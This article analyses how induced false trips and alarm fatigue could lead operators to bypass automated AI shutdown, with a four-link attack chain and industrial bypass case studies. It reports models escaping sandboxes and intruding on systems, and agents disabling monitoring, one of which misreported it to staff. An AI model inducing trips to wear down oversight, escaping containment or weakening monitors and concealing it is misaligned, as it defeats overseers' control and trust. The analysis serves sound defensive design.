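# Spurious-trip attacks and alarm fatigue as ways to disable automated AI shutdown

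## How automated AI shutdown works and how false trips can defeat it

An automated AI shutdown is a mechanism that stops an AI system when its monitors signal danger. Chemical plants and nuclear reactors have used similar mechanisms for decades, and in 2026 OpenAI began building one for its research models. Engineers use the word *trip* for a stop that a monitor or sensor triggers automatically. A *spurious trip* is a trip that happens when there is no danger, whatever the cause, such as a faulty sensor or a badly tuned classifier. An *induced trip* is a spurious trip that someone, or the AI, causes on purpose.

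Every spurious trip interrupts harmless work, which gives the people who lose that work a reason to want the shutdown bypassed. A *bypass* is any step that keeps the shutdown from acting, such as disabling it, exempting some activity from it or overriding its stops. An attacker with no access to the shutdown's controls can try to cause false stops until the operators who have access bypass it. How feasible this is depends on what must happen between a suspicious event and a stop.

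### One alarm from monitor to restart

OpenAI has described its system in enough detail to trace an alarm through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations, and one team had seen warning signs in late May that did not lead to a response in time. OpenAI therefore extended its monitoring and attached a stopping rule to it.

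A monitor raises the alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one with several stages. Activation classifiers, which are detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, run at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs such as data theft or an attempt to defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored.

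A monitor's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of dangerous cases it lets through. Designers can usually lower one by letting the other rise. OpenAI tunes its classifiers to miss as little as possible and accepts some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company also sends a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag to the next stage, which can reveal what they miss.

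Monitors can miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks escaped detection every time, and only eight set off the monitor on every run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a more encouraging result. When OpenAI replayed the recorded July activity through its newer monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated computer in which they were supposed to work, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitor on the kinds of behavior found in the July investigation, so the replay tested it on a known case. The replay also doesn't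 show how many harmless runs the same monitor would flag.

That number matters because of the *base rate*, the share of monitored cases that are actually dangerous. In an invented example, a monitor checks a million agent sessions a month, ten of which are dangerous. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, it flags nine dangerous sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Those error rates would be excellent for most classifiers, yet the people who answer the alarms would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. This would probably cause *alarm fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to alarms and respond to them less after many that needed no action.

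The *trigger threshold* is how strong a monitor's evidence must be for the shutdown to act. OpenAI defines its threshold for a highest-priority alert in words, as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. A designer can also start by setting a *spurious-trip budget*, the largest number of spurious trips allowed in a given period, and then look for a threshold that stays within it. Where several sensors watch for the same danger, *M-out-of-N voting* trips the shutdown only when at least M of the N sensors signal danger. Under a two-out-of-three rule, one faulty sensor cannot cause a shutdown by itself. OpenAI's stages work differently because the later ones mostly receive what the earlier ones passed on.

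The highest-priority alert pages OpenAI's safety, security and research teams, who check whether it is real. Such a check, by a person or a second system, is a *confirmation step*. It needs a *timeout default*, which is what happens if nobody resolves the alarm within the time allowed. OpenAI's default is to stop, so it expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. This rule is a compromise between speed and accuracy, and it has weaknesses of its own. The pause is not strictly a trip, because a person has to carry it out. But an alert should still lead to a pause unless somebody finds evidence that it is false, so nearly everything that applies to a trip applies here too.

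The 30 minutes come on top of the time it takes to issue the alert, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before the responders had to decide. If the replay is a fair guide, a response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, but an agent that needed only minutes to do its damage would finish before the deadline.

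The stop itself now runs through *Control Room*, a system OpenAI announced in November. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Control Room gives each research job an identifier. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Within 35 seconds of Control Room recording a job as terminated, the engine starts rejecting its requests. The delay occurs because the engine briefly relies on stored permissions to handle the volume of requests. The job's own code may keep running, but it can't get any more output from the model.

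If Control Room fails, the engine denies every request until the service returns, which engineers call failing closed. This keeps an attacker from escaping the shutdown by breaking Control Room, but it also lets a software fault halt a great deal of harmless research. Such a stop is not strictly a trip, because no monitor has reported danger, though the researchers still lose their work.

How much disruption a false stop causes depends on its scope. Control Room can end a single job. Axios reported that Agent Kill Switch, a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. A false stop of one request may go unnoticed, but managers will call about one that takes down an account.

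The last step is the restart, when someone has to decide whether the danger was real and whether its cause is gone. After July, OpenAI restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed its workloads one at a time to determine which could safely resume. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The same sequence occurred on a smaller scale in September, when a model exploited a configuration error during training to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to the Russian outlet The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. That alarm was real, but the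 rule would also have called for a pause if the alarm had been false and nobody could show it.

### The state of the system in December 2026

OpenAI has changed several parts of its shutdown design since August. That month it stated an "end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2 it told two members of Congress that its engineers were building automated shutdown capabilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reported that the process still depended on people at that point.

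OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four layers that the monitor had by October 29. The classifiers remain the first layer for much of the traffic. Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of the coding agent Codex skip the classifiers and go straight to a reviewing model, which reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs the events and can write and run code to examine the evidence. The first check on some of the runs that OpenAI has most reason to worry about therefore now happens at the end of each turn instead of at every token.

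Control Room brought the larger change, because a monitor can now itself order a job terminated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) that the monitor either raises an alert or pauses the job directly, depending on the risk. So a fully automatic trip is technically possible in OpenAI's research systems. As of December 3, OpenAI had not disclosed how often Control Room had terminated jobs or how many false alerts had led to a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. Without those figures, an outsider cannot estimate the pressure on OpenAI's staff to loosen the system.

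### Shutdown on government order

The phrase "AI kill switch" is also used in legislation, for a shutdown triggered by an official's decision. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off or suspend users and shut the model down, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. It would apply to systems built with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the operator offers the system to others and took in at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If the Secretary determined that a covered incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defiance could cost it $20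 million a day. The bill would not require companies to let a monitor stop a system automatically, and it sets no limit on how often such a stop may be false. It does count an AI's subversion of "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism" as a loss of control, and deliberately induced trips might well qualify, though only outside structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and on November 26 it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate bill, which Senator Rand Paul blocked from fast-track passage in September, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

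### How induced trips can disable a shutdown

The attack on an automated shutdown runs through four links:

1. Someone, or the AI, induces trips.
2. The operators take those trips for faults in the shutdown.
3. The operators bypass the shutdown or loosen it.
4. Real danger arises, and the shutdown does not stop it.

The first link requires the attacker to repeatedly produce something the monitor will flag as dangerous. An outsider needs a way to get content or activity to the AI or its monitor. The AI already has that access, since the monitor examines its behavior. The false evidence must also get through the confirmation step. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, it only has to leave responders in doubt for half an hour, not convince them that the danger is real. An alarm that they clear in ten minutes stops nothing, but it takes up ten minutes of their attention, which may help the attacker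 at the next link.

At the second link, the induced trips must look like ordinary monitor errors. A low base rate helps hide them. In the invented example above, with 1,000 false alarms a month, another 50 would hardly stand out, but they would hardly annoy anyone either. To change what operators do, the induced trips must add noticeably to their burden, and a sudden jump in trips would prompt a competent engineer to look for a cause. If the engineer traces the trips to one source, the operators learn that they have an adversary and will probably tighten the shutdown. The attack is therefore most promising against a system whose operators are already close to the limit of what they will tolerate.

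The third link requires a motive and the means. The motive is the high cost of stopping frontier research. OpenAI wrote that its security work after July had brought "great cost and delays", and that work had management's full backing, which spurious trips lack. As for means, somebody must have the authority to disable the shutdown, exempt a class of jobs or raise the trigger threshold, and no reviewer can block the change. Raising the threshold is the easiest step to defend because the shutdown still exists and still trips on strong evidence, although its miss rate has gone up.

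AI agents, as well as operators, can carry out a bypass. In October 2026 OpenAI's own agents twice weakened the monitoring of AI agents, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI дважды отключили системы контроля в октябре*, a Russian report that cites the Financial Times. One agent switched off automatic notifications to an OpenAI team. A few days later another removed a monitoring system and told staff the opposite. Both had considered whether to keep the controls, and both read standard coding instructions as permission to weaken them. There is no sign that false alarms played any part. The incidents matter for the third link because a company that delegates engineering work to agents increases the number of actors able to weaken a shutdown, including some of the systems under supervision.

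The fourth link requires that the bypass cover the activity in which the danger arises, that it still be in force at that moment, and that no other safeguard catch the problem. An exemption for one noisy type of job does little for an attacker who cannot work inside that type of job. This link held in July, when the monitors did not cover the evaluations in question and the agents had days in which to spread, although that gap did not come from anyone bypassing the monitors through fatigue.

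The attack fails if any link fails, which helps the designer. If each link held with a probability of one half, given that the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would succeed one time in sixteen. The real odds are worse for the defender because an attacker can try again, and every attempt adds to the false alarms operators have seen. The first link also may not need an attacker. Ordinary spurious trips push operators toward a bypass just as induced ones do, so an adversary can sometimes wait until operators bypass a badly tuned monitor and then exploit the gap.

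### Denial of service, evasion and the Nuisance adversary

Induced trips resemble two better-known attacks, denial of service and evasion. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker's goal is the downtime itself. In evasion, the attacker avoids setting off an alarm so that a harmful act goes unnoticed. An attacker who induces trips to disable automated shutdown sets off many alarms now so that none will sound later, and the downtime is only a means to that end.

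The differences matter because the natural defense against one attack can help another. Operators facing a denial of service want to restart the system as fast as they can. If the stop was an induced trip, a hasty restart with an exemption for whatever triggered it gives the attacker the third link. Operators worried about evasion would naturally lower the trigger threshold so that weaker evidence is enough to stop the system, but this also makes trips easier to induce.

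*Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, a 2004 paper by Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, described this kind of attacker as part of work to redesign LOCKSS, a system in which libraries' computers jointly preserve academic journals. The paper sorts attackers by intention. The "Stealth" adversary tries to damage the system before being detected, which corresponds to evasion. The "Attrition" adversary tries to stop the system for long enough to hurt the organization behind it, which is denial of service. The paper places the "Nuisance" adversary between these two. Its goal is "to discredit the system by continually raising intrusion alarms", without causing damage or preventing the system from functioning. The purpose might be to get administrators to disable or ignore the alarms "as a prelude to other forms of attack".

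The Nuisance adversary is a close but imperfect model for attacks on AI shutdown. An intrusion alarm in 2004 took up an administrator's time, whereas a trip halts the work itself, so an attacker who induces trips has more leverage than the Nuisance adversary had. The attack is also more visible, because people investigate lost work more readily than a noisy log. Rosenthal and colleagues cited actual worms and viruses for the Attrition adversary and for another that steals services, but gave only a hypothetical for the Nuisance adversary.

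## Safety systems that operators bypassed because of unwanted trips

People have disabled safety devices in factories, on an oil rig, at an airport's radar facility and in their own kitchens because the devices went off too often or got in the way. Cases like these are the main evidence for the third link of the attack, in which operators respond to repeated trips by bypassing the shutdown. Nobody caused the trips on purpose, so the cases show that ordinary annoyance and cost can be enough to make people disable a safety device.

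Unwanted trips have three different causes, though operators tend to call them all false. A faulty sensor may report something that isn't there. A threshold may be set too tight, so the device trips on accurate readings that are common in safe operation. Or the device may correctly detect what it is meant to detect, but the operators think that condition is harmless. Similarly, an AI classifier used as a monitor might malfunction after a model update, flag every job that touches security code, or correctly report that an agent has worked around a permission its user considers unnecessary. Engineers can repair the monitor in the first case and retune it in the second. In the third, someone has to determine whether the condition is dangerous, because the operators may well be wrong.

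Bypasses also differ in who makes them. A worker can rig up a private workaround, a manager can decide to silence the device, or an authority can withdraw the whole mechanism.

### Workarounds by workers and residents

The best figures on private workarounds come from German factories, where machines have protective devices such as doors that stop the machine when someone opens them and light barriers that stop it when someone reaches in. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires about metalworking companies, most of them completed by safety inspectors and safety engineers. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%.

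Inspectors on the same project also examined 202 defeated guards on the shop floor. According to the full report from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, about three-quarters of the workarounds took no great effort, and the average one took 12 minutes. People could have reversed 90% of them quickly, but a guard defeated for one particular task usually stayed defeated once the machine went back to automatic running.

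Most of these guards were working properly when people bypassed them. About 43% of the reasons given on the questionnaire concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output. Operators on the shop floor most often mentioned speed and a better view of the process. False trips were not among the leading reasons. On a scale of one to six, operators rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, and inspectors rated it at 4.23. DGUV's explanation is that operators who work on a machine with a bypassed guard every day, usually without an accident, come to believe it is safe. People could easily make the same mistake with a bypassed AI monitor. If real danger is rare, one would expect several months without an incident whether or not the monitor was needed.

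A second survey, published in 2024 as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered answers from 839 people between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were temporarily defeated on 17.2% of machines and permanently defeated on another 10%. These figures don't establish an improvement since 2006, because the first survey counted devices in metalworking, while the second counted machines in many industries. In wood and metal processing, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines.

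Just over half of the respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in a company where they worked or which they supervised. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV gives accident rates of 36.8% for the companies that tolerated it and 17.9% for the others. Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because the tolerant companies also paid less attention to the subject in training and when buying machines.

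About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, but only 15% said this about light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices. DGUV attributes the gap to how much each type hinders the work. If that carries over to AI, operators would probably tolerate narrow stops more readily than broad ones, even at the same false-positive rate.

Both German surveys rely on respondents' estimates, and the second recruited through trade fairs, trade journals and social media. Their great advantage is that they didn't start from accidents. They show that bypassing is common in ordinary workplaces, but they provide little evidence about whether false trips cause it.

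A randomized trial of home smoke alarms fills some of that gap. In *Randomized controlled trial of ionization and photoelectric smoke alarm functionality*, Mueller, Sidman and colleagues (2008) gave more than 750 households in Washington State either an ionization alarm or a photoelectric alarm, which is less prone to sound at cooking fumes. Nine months later, 20% of the ionization alarms no longer worked, compared with 5% of the photoelectric alarms, and the ionization alarms were more likely to have a missing battery or to be disconnected.

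Households were assigned alarms at random, so careless residents can't explain the difference. This is therefore the section's clearest evidence that nuisance alarms lead people to disable a device. It is also the case least like an AI company, because a resident can take the battery out without anyone's permission. Even among the type more prone to nuisance alarms, four out of five still worked.

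### Interlocks in chemical plants

Chemical plants use interlocks, which block a dangerous action or force a protective one. Engineers there have long considered spurious trips dangerous as well as expensive. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that a high spurious trip rate undermines operators' trust and may lead them to bypass the safety function, temporarily or permanently. Each unnecessary stop also requires a restart, during which people can make mistakes. The industry's safety standard, IEC 61511, therefore requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for every automatic safety function, in effect a spurious-trip budget. Ye adds that safety engineers often neglect this requirement because they are preoccupied with whether the function will work when needed.

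In *Visual Aid to Reduce Spurious Trips and Nuisance Alarms*, Ebrahim and Fisher write that each safety study encourages well-meaning engineers to add more trips and alarms, with little thought for whether anyone can run the plant afterwards. They say operators then cannot run the plant without bypassing many of its interlocks, and that some bypasses stay on longer than necessary or forever. Ebrahim and Fisher are consultants and, like Ye, they rely on professional judgment here and give no counts.

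Accident investigations confirm that bypassed interlocks can kill people, but they explain less about why operators bypassed them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) describes a reactor startup in Pasadena, Texas, in May 2018. A manual valve that should have been open was closed, which held up the transfer of liquid out of the reactor. While looking for the problem, operators disabled an interlock that would have cooled the reactor if its pressure rose too high, and then continued the startup. The pressure then rose too high, and the emergency relief system released ethylene through horizontal pipes into an area where contractors were working, some of them welding. The resulting fire injured 23 people. Staff had not used Kuraray's procedure for bypassing interlocks.

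The Board also recalls a 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, that killed five workers. Bypassing an interlock had made it possible to open the bottom valve of a reactor that was full, hot and under pressure.

At Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, an interlock was supposed to stop workers from adding methomyl, a highly reactive chemical, too soon. During a troubled startup in August 2008, the interlock was bypassed, as it had been in earlier operations with managers' knowledge, according to ISHN, a trade magazine. Staff had also forgotten to fill the vessel with solvent first. The reaction ran out of control and caused an explosion that killed two workers, Claims Journal (2011) reported.

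None of these accounts gives repeated false trips as the reason for the bypass. At Kuraray and Bayer, the operators were trying to get through a difficult startup. The Board's report cites industry guidance that lists an intermittent fault as one reason for a bypass, alongside maintenance, troubleshooting, higher production and convenience. The accidents are therefore much better evidence for the fourth link in the attack, from a bypass to harm, than for the third.

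### Management decisions on Deepwater Horizon and at Guam

The *Deepwater Horizon*, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) found that the crew routinely set certain gas detectors to an "inhibited" mode so that false alarms would not wake people. In this mode, the detectors still reported gas to the control panel but did not sound an alarm.

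The rig's leadership decided to inhibit the fire alarm system, according to testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010). Williams, the technician who testified, had discovered about a year earlier that the system was inhibited. He was told that everyone from the offshore installation manager down wanted to avoid being woken at 3 a.m. He complained repeatedly, the last time three days before the explosion.

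The accounts give no count of the false alarms. gCaptain's *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW* mentions smoke in the welding shop and steam from showers as things that could falsely trigger a fire sensor. A sensor that reacts to steam as it would to smoke isn't broken, but its false alarms are as much a problem for the crew as those from a broken one. Repairing the sensors or changing their thresholds would not necessarily have helped. Another kind of sensor in those rooms would probably have been a better remedy.

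Transocean denied bypassing the alarms. In a statement carried by Fox News, the company said that the rig's alarms were in good condition and monitored from the bridge, where a person sounded the general alarm "only when conditions require". It added, correctly, that too many false alarms can be a safety risk. Both sides agree that gas could set off a signal on the bridge without waking anyone until a person there sounded the general alarm.

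The rig had replaced an automatic alarm with one that sounded only if a person confirmed it, like an AI shutdown that waits indefinitely for human approval. On the night of the explosion, several gas alarms reached the bridge. The crew did not sound the general alarm after the first two, although procedure required it. The gas detectors were not set to stop the main engines automatically, and nobody shut the engines down manually. The bridge crew had neither training nor procedures on when to do so. The U.S. Coast Guard thought that an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine room area. It also suggested that visiting company executives may have distracted the people in charge, so the inhibited alarms were at most one cause among several.

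A second bypass on the rig had lasted longer. The crew had bypassed a system meant to cut electrical power if the ventilation's safety features failed, since gas could then reach an ignition source. Someone had told the chief electrician that the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet did the same. The Coast Guard's summary doesn't include the reason for this bypass, and the crew may not have known it after five years.

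Guam is a much better documented example of a temporary bypass becoming permanent. Korean Air Flight 801 hit high ground while approaching the island's airport on August 6, 1997, and 228 of the 254 people on board died, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The FAA, which runs U.S. air traffic control, had a system there that alerts controllers when radar shows an aircraft flying too low. The system gave no alert because the FAA had blocked its alerts in almost all of Guam's airspace.

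According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the U.S. accident investigation, staff prepared new software settings in March 1993 to eliminate numerous nuisance alerts. The settings restricted the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The local facility, the regional office and the FAA's technical center reportedly agreed to this as a stopgap, but no document records the agreement. The change took effect in February 1995. In July, evaluators noted that the system was inhibited, but no action followed. In February 1996 staff prepared a new version with the same settings, which went into use that April. The stopgap had been in force for about two and a half years when the aircraft crashed.

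The FAA restored the warning 17 days later, after adjusting the settings to reduce excessive alerts. This suggests that an overly tight threshold had caused at least part of the problem and that a better solution than turning the warning off had been available. The system still produced about 18 nuisance alerts a day, which controllers had to tolerate while the work continued.

The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the captain's handling of the approach and the other two crew members' failure to monitor it. It listed the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning as a contributing factor. As on the rig, the bypass removed a last chance to prevent the disaster but did not start it. Bypassing an AI shutdown would often have the same effect, because the shutdown is meant to act after something else has gone wrong.

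### Withdrawal of China's stock-market circuit breaker

A circuit breaker on a stock exchange halts trading when prices fall or rise too far. China's first market-wide one took effect at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in the CSI 300 index, which tracks large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index's fall set off both halts. On January 7 it set off both again, and the session lasted less than half an hour. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the mechanism.

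China's circuit breaker correctly detected that prices had fallen, but its thresholds were poorly set. U.S. exchanges close for the day only after a fall of 20%, while China's second threshold was just two percentage points beyond its first. The regulator thought this had created a "magnet effect", in which investors who saw the index nearing a halt rushed to sell before it came and so pushed the index toward it. Such a mechanism partly causes its own trips, because it changes the behavior it measures. Removing the circuit breaker didn't end the fall, and Chinese shares lost more than a fifth of their value in January.

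China's regulator ended its new stock market circuit breaker after two days of trips, whereas Guam's controllers could put up with 18 nuisance alerts a day while engineers worked on the settings. The number of trips evidently matters less than how much disruption each one causes and whom it affects. An alert takes a controller a moment, but each closure locked every investor in China out of the market at once, and the regulator could end the closures with a single decision.

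### How U.S. nuclear plants cut trips and kept the protection

Nuclear operators also have a strong reason to avoid trips. After a trip, or "scram" (a rapid reactor shutdown), U.S. reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power, according to *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a tally kept by the trade website NukeWorker. In 1980 the median U.S. plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020). In 2000 the median was zero for the third year in a row. Total unplanned trips fell from 285 in 1988 to 44 in 2018.

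The plants did this mainly by preventing the disturbances that set off the protection. In an early analysis, the NRC, the U.S. nuclear regulator, counted an average of 6.5 trips per plant per year. It traced 40% of them to equipment failure alone and 47% to people's activities during testing, maintenance and other work. Operators started the remaining 13% by hand. Of the trips caused by equipment failure, 82% were responses to a real disturbance in the plant and 18% were spurious. Desensitizing the protection system would therefore have been a poor remedy, because most of those trips were responses to problems elsewhere in the plant that needed fixing.

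In 1985 an industry council committed every U.S. nuclear utility to reducing unplanned scrams. *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* describes how the owners of boiling water reactors responded by tracing the root causes of scrams and sharing what they learned. *Protection system modifications in Westinghouse pressurized water reactors* reports that the owners of Westinghouse reactors reviewed their trips since 1979 and found that about 40% of the automatic ones came from the feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives part of the credit for fewer scrams to a later search for single components whose failure could trip a reactor, and Idaho National Laboratory later recommended duplicate controls for feedwater pumps.

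The nuclear industry also loosened some thresholds. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes an effort to relax or eliminate certain trip settings, using calculations of how heat and water behave in the reactor to find out what could safely be given up. The FAA also changed settings at Guam to stop unwanted alerts, but did so without even recording the decision.

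A falling trip count could also mean that operators had quietly weakened the protection, so the figures need an independent check. The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that fewer disturbances and more reliable equipment cut the estimated risk of reactor core damage by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. The institute is the industry's lobby, but the estimates use the regulator's risk models and data. The NRC says that the average number of significant reactor events per year has stayed near zero for more than 25 years. One would expect worse results on both measures if operators had been defeating their safety systems on a large scale.

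The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards and inspects plants, warned the NRC at the time that public and official attention to scram counts could lead operators into unsafe practices. An operator judged on scrams may hesitate to shut down a reactor that needs it. AI companies would face the same problem if they judged their safety teams only by the number of spurious trips.

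Unneeded activations can also worsen operators' response to a needed one. The NRC worried that operators who had seen many unnecessary injections of emergency cooling water might learn to switch it off without checking whether the reactor needed it. This would be alarm fatigue among highly trained staff. Experiments on alarm response examine alarm fatigue directly.

### How well the cases carry over to AI shutdown

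Official investigations begin with an accident, so they cover bypasses that preceded harm but leave out harmless bypasses and operators who tolerated false trips. Accident reports alone therefore can't be used to estimate how likely operators are to bypass a system after a given number of spurious trips. The German surveys and the smoke alarm trial don't start from accidents, but the surveys are mostly about safeguards that hinder work, and the trial studied people at home.

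Heavy nuisance alerting did not always lead to a bypass, even within one agency using the same kind of equipment. The Guam inquiry provides a rough comparison group. After the crash, the FAA recertified the low-altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it and found a problem at one, Fayetteville, North Carolina, where the settings had not been updated for a new radar. Flight tests at 23 sites then found one more inhibited area that nobody had known about, at Florence, South Carolina. Meanwhile, Aspen and Palm Springs were producing numerous alerts, so their warnings were still on.

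The trips in these cases were accidental, although industrial safety systems have also been attacked, most famously with the Triton malware. A leaking valve or a badly chosen threshold keeps causing the same kind of trip until an engineer finds it, which is why root-cause analysis worked so well for nuclear plants. An adversary can switch to a new trigger once engineers have dealt with the old one, so the same program would probably reduce the trip rate more slowly, if at all. On the other hand, discovering an adversary behind the trips could give operators a reason to keep a troublesome safeguard, which the operators in these cases did not have.

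Like the FAA at Guam, AI companies control their safeguards through software, so one setting can exempt almost everything and the next version can keep the exemption without anyone choosing it again. Like the chemical plants, they constantly start up new processes that they don't fully understand, and people most often bypass safeguards while troubleshooting. The nuclear record shows that operators can avoid bypasses even when each trip means days of lost output, but the plants that did so had a lot of help from a regulator that counts trips, an industry body that inspects plants, and competitors that share the causes of their failures. AI companies mostly lack this kind of outside help.

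## How repeated false alarms change the way people respond

People who stop taking a shutdown system's alarms seriously can defeat a shutdown without touching its controls. Among AI products, the best data on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing those prompts with a classifier called auto mode and published its reasons.

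### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. An outside research vendor recruited them and observed them as they did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior counted. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

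The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode had allowed, so having a tester review the commands its classifier allowed would have raised the total from 937 to 943, if the tester behaved the same way.

Testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like alarm fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the fastest clickers. The low starting rate is at least as worrying as the decline, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command before the session had much time to tire them. They may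 have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, or cared less about code that wasn't theirs.

Anthropic's usage data come from people doing real work. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But the same product also asks users to approve plans, and they rejected 39% of those, so they were evidently willing to refuse. (A plan also gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste.)

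Many users had stopped seeing the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that exempted some shell commands from the prompts, and this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules let through practically anything. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. This shift from annoyance to bypass is the third link of the attack, and here it happened in an AI product without an attacker.

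Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also had a product to promote. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it admitted that the classifier missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped.

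Unlike a shutdown alarm, a permission prompt appears before every action of a certain kind, whether or not anything looks suspicious, and the person who answers it wants to get on with something else. OpenAI's safety responders get a page only after a monitor has found evidence of danger, and checking it is their job. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such a team would recognize a real emergency, but a better one for someone who reviews many weak flags.

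### Why people stop responding

Researchers call the loss of response after false alarms the *cry-wolf effect*. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) cites the psychologist Breznitz's 1984 work for the idea, and lists it among several studies that found people respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms.

What people learn from experience is the share of alarms that turn out to be true. They can't learn the monitor's false-positive rate, because they never see the harmless cases that it passed over in silence. If b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-positive rate, then

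share of alarms that are true = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on how often real faults occur. Manzey and colleagues simulated an alarm with a fixed miss rate of 20% and a fixed false-positive rate of 40%. By changing only the frequency of real faults, from about 5% of cases to about 82%, they varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90%. So if AI companies make their models safer without changing the monitor, its alarms become less believable.

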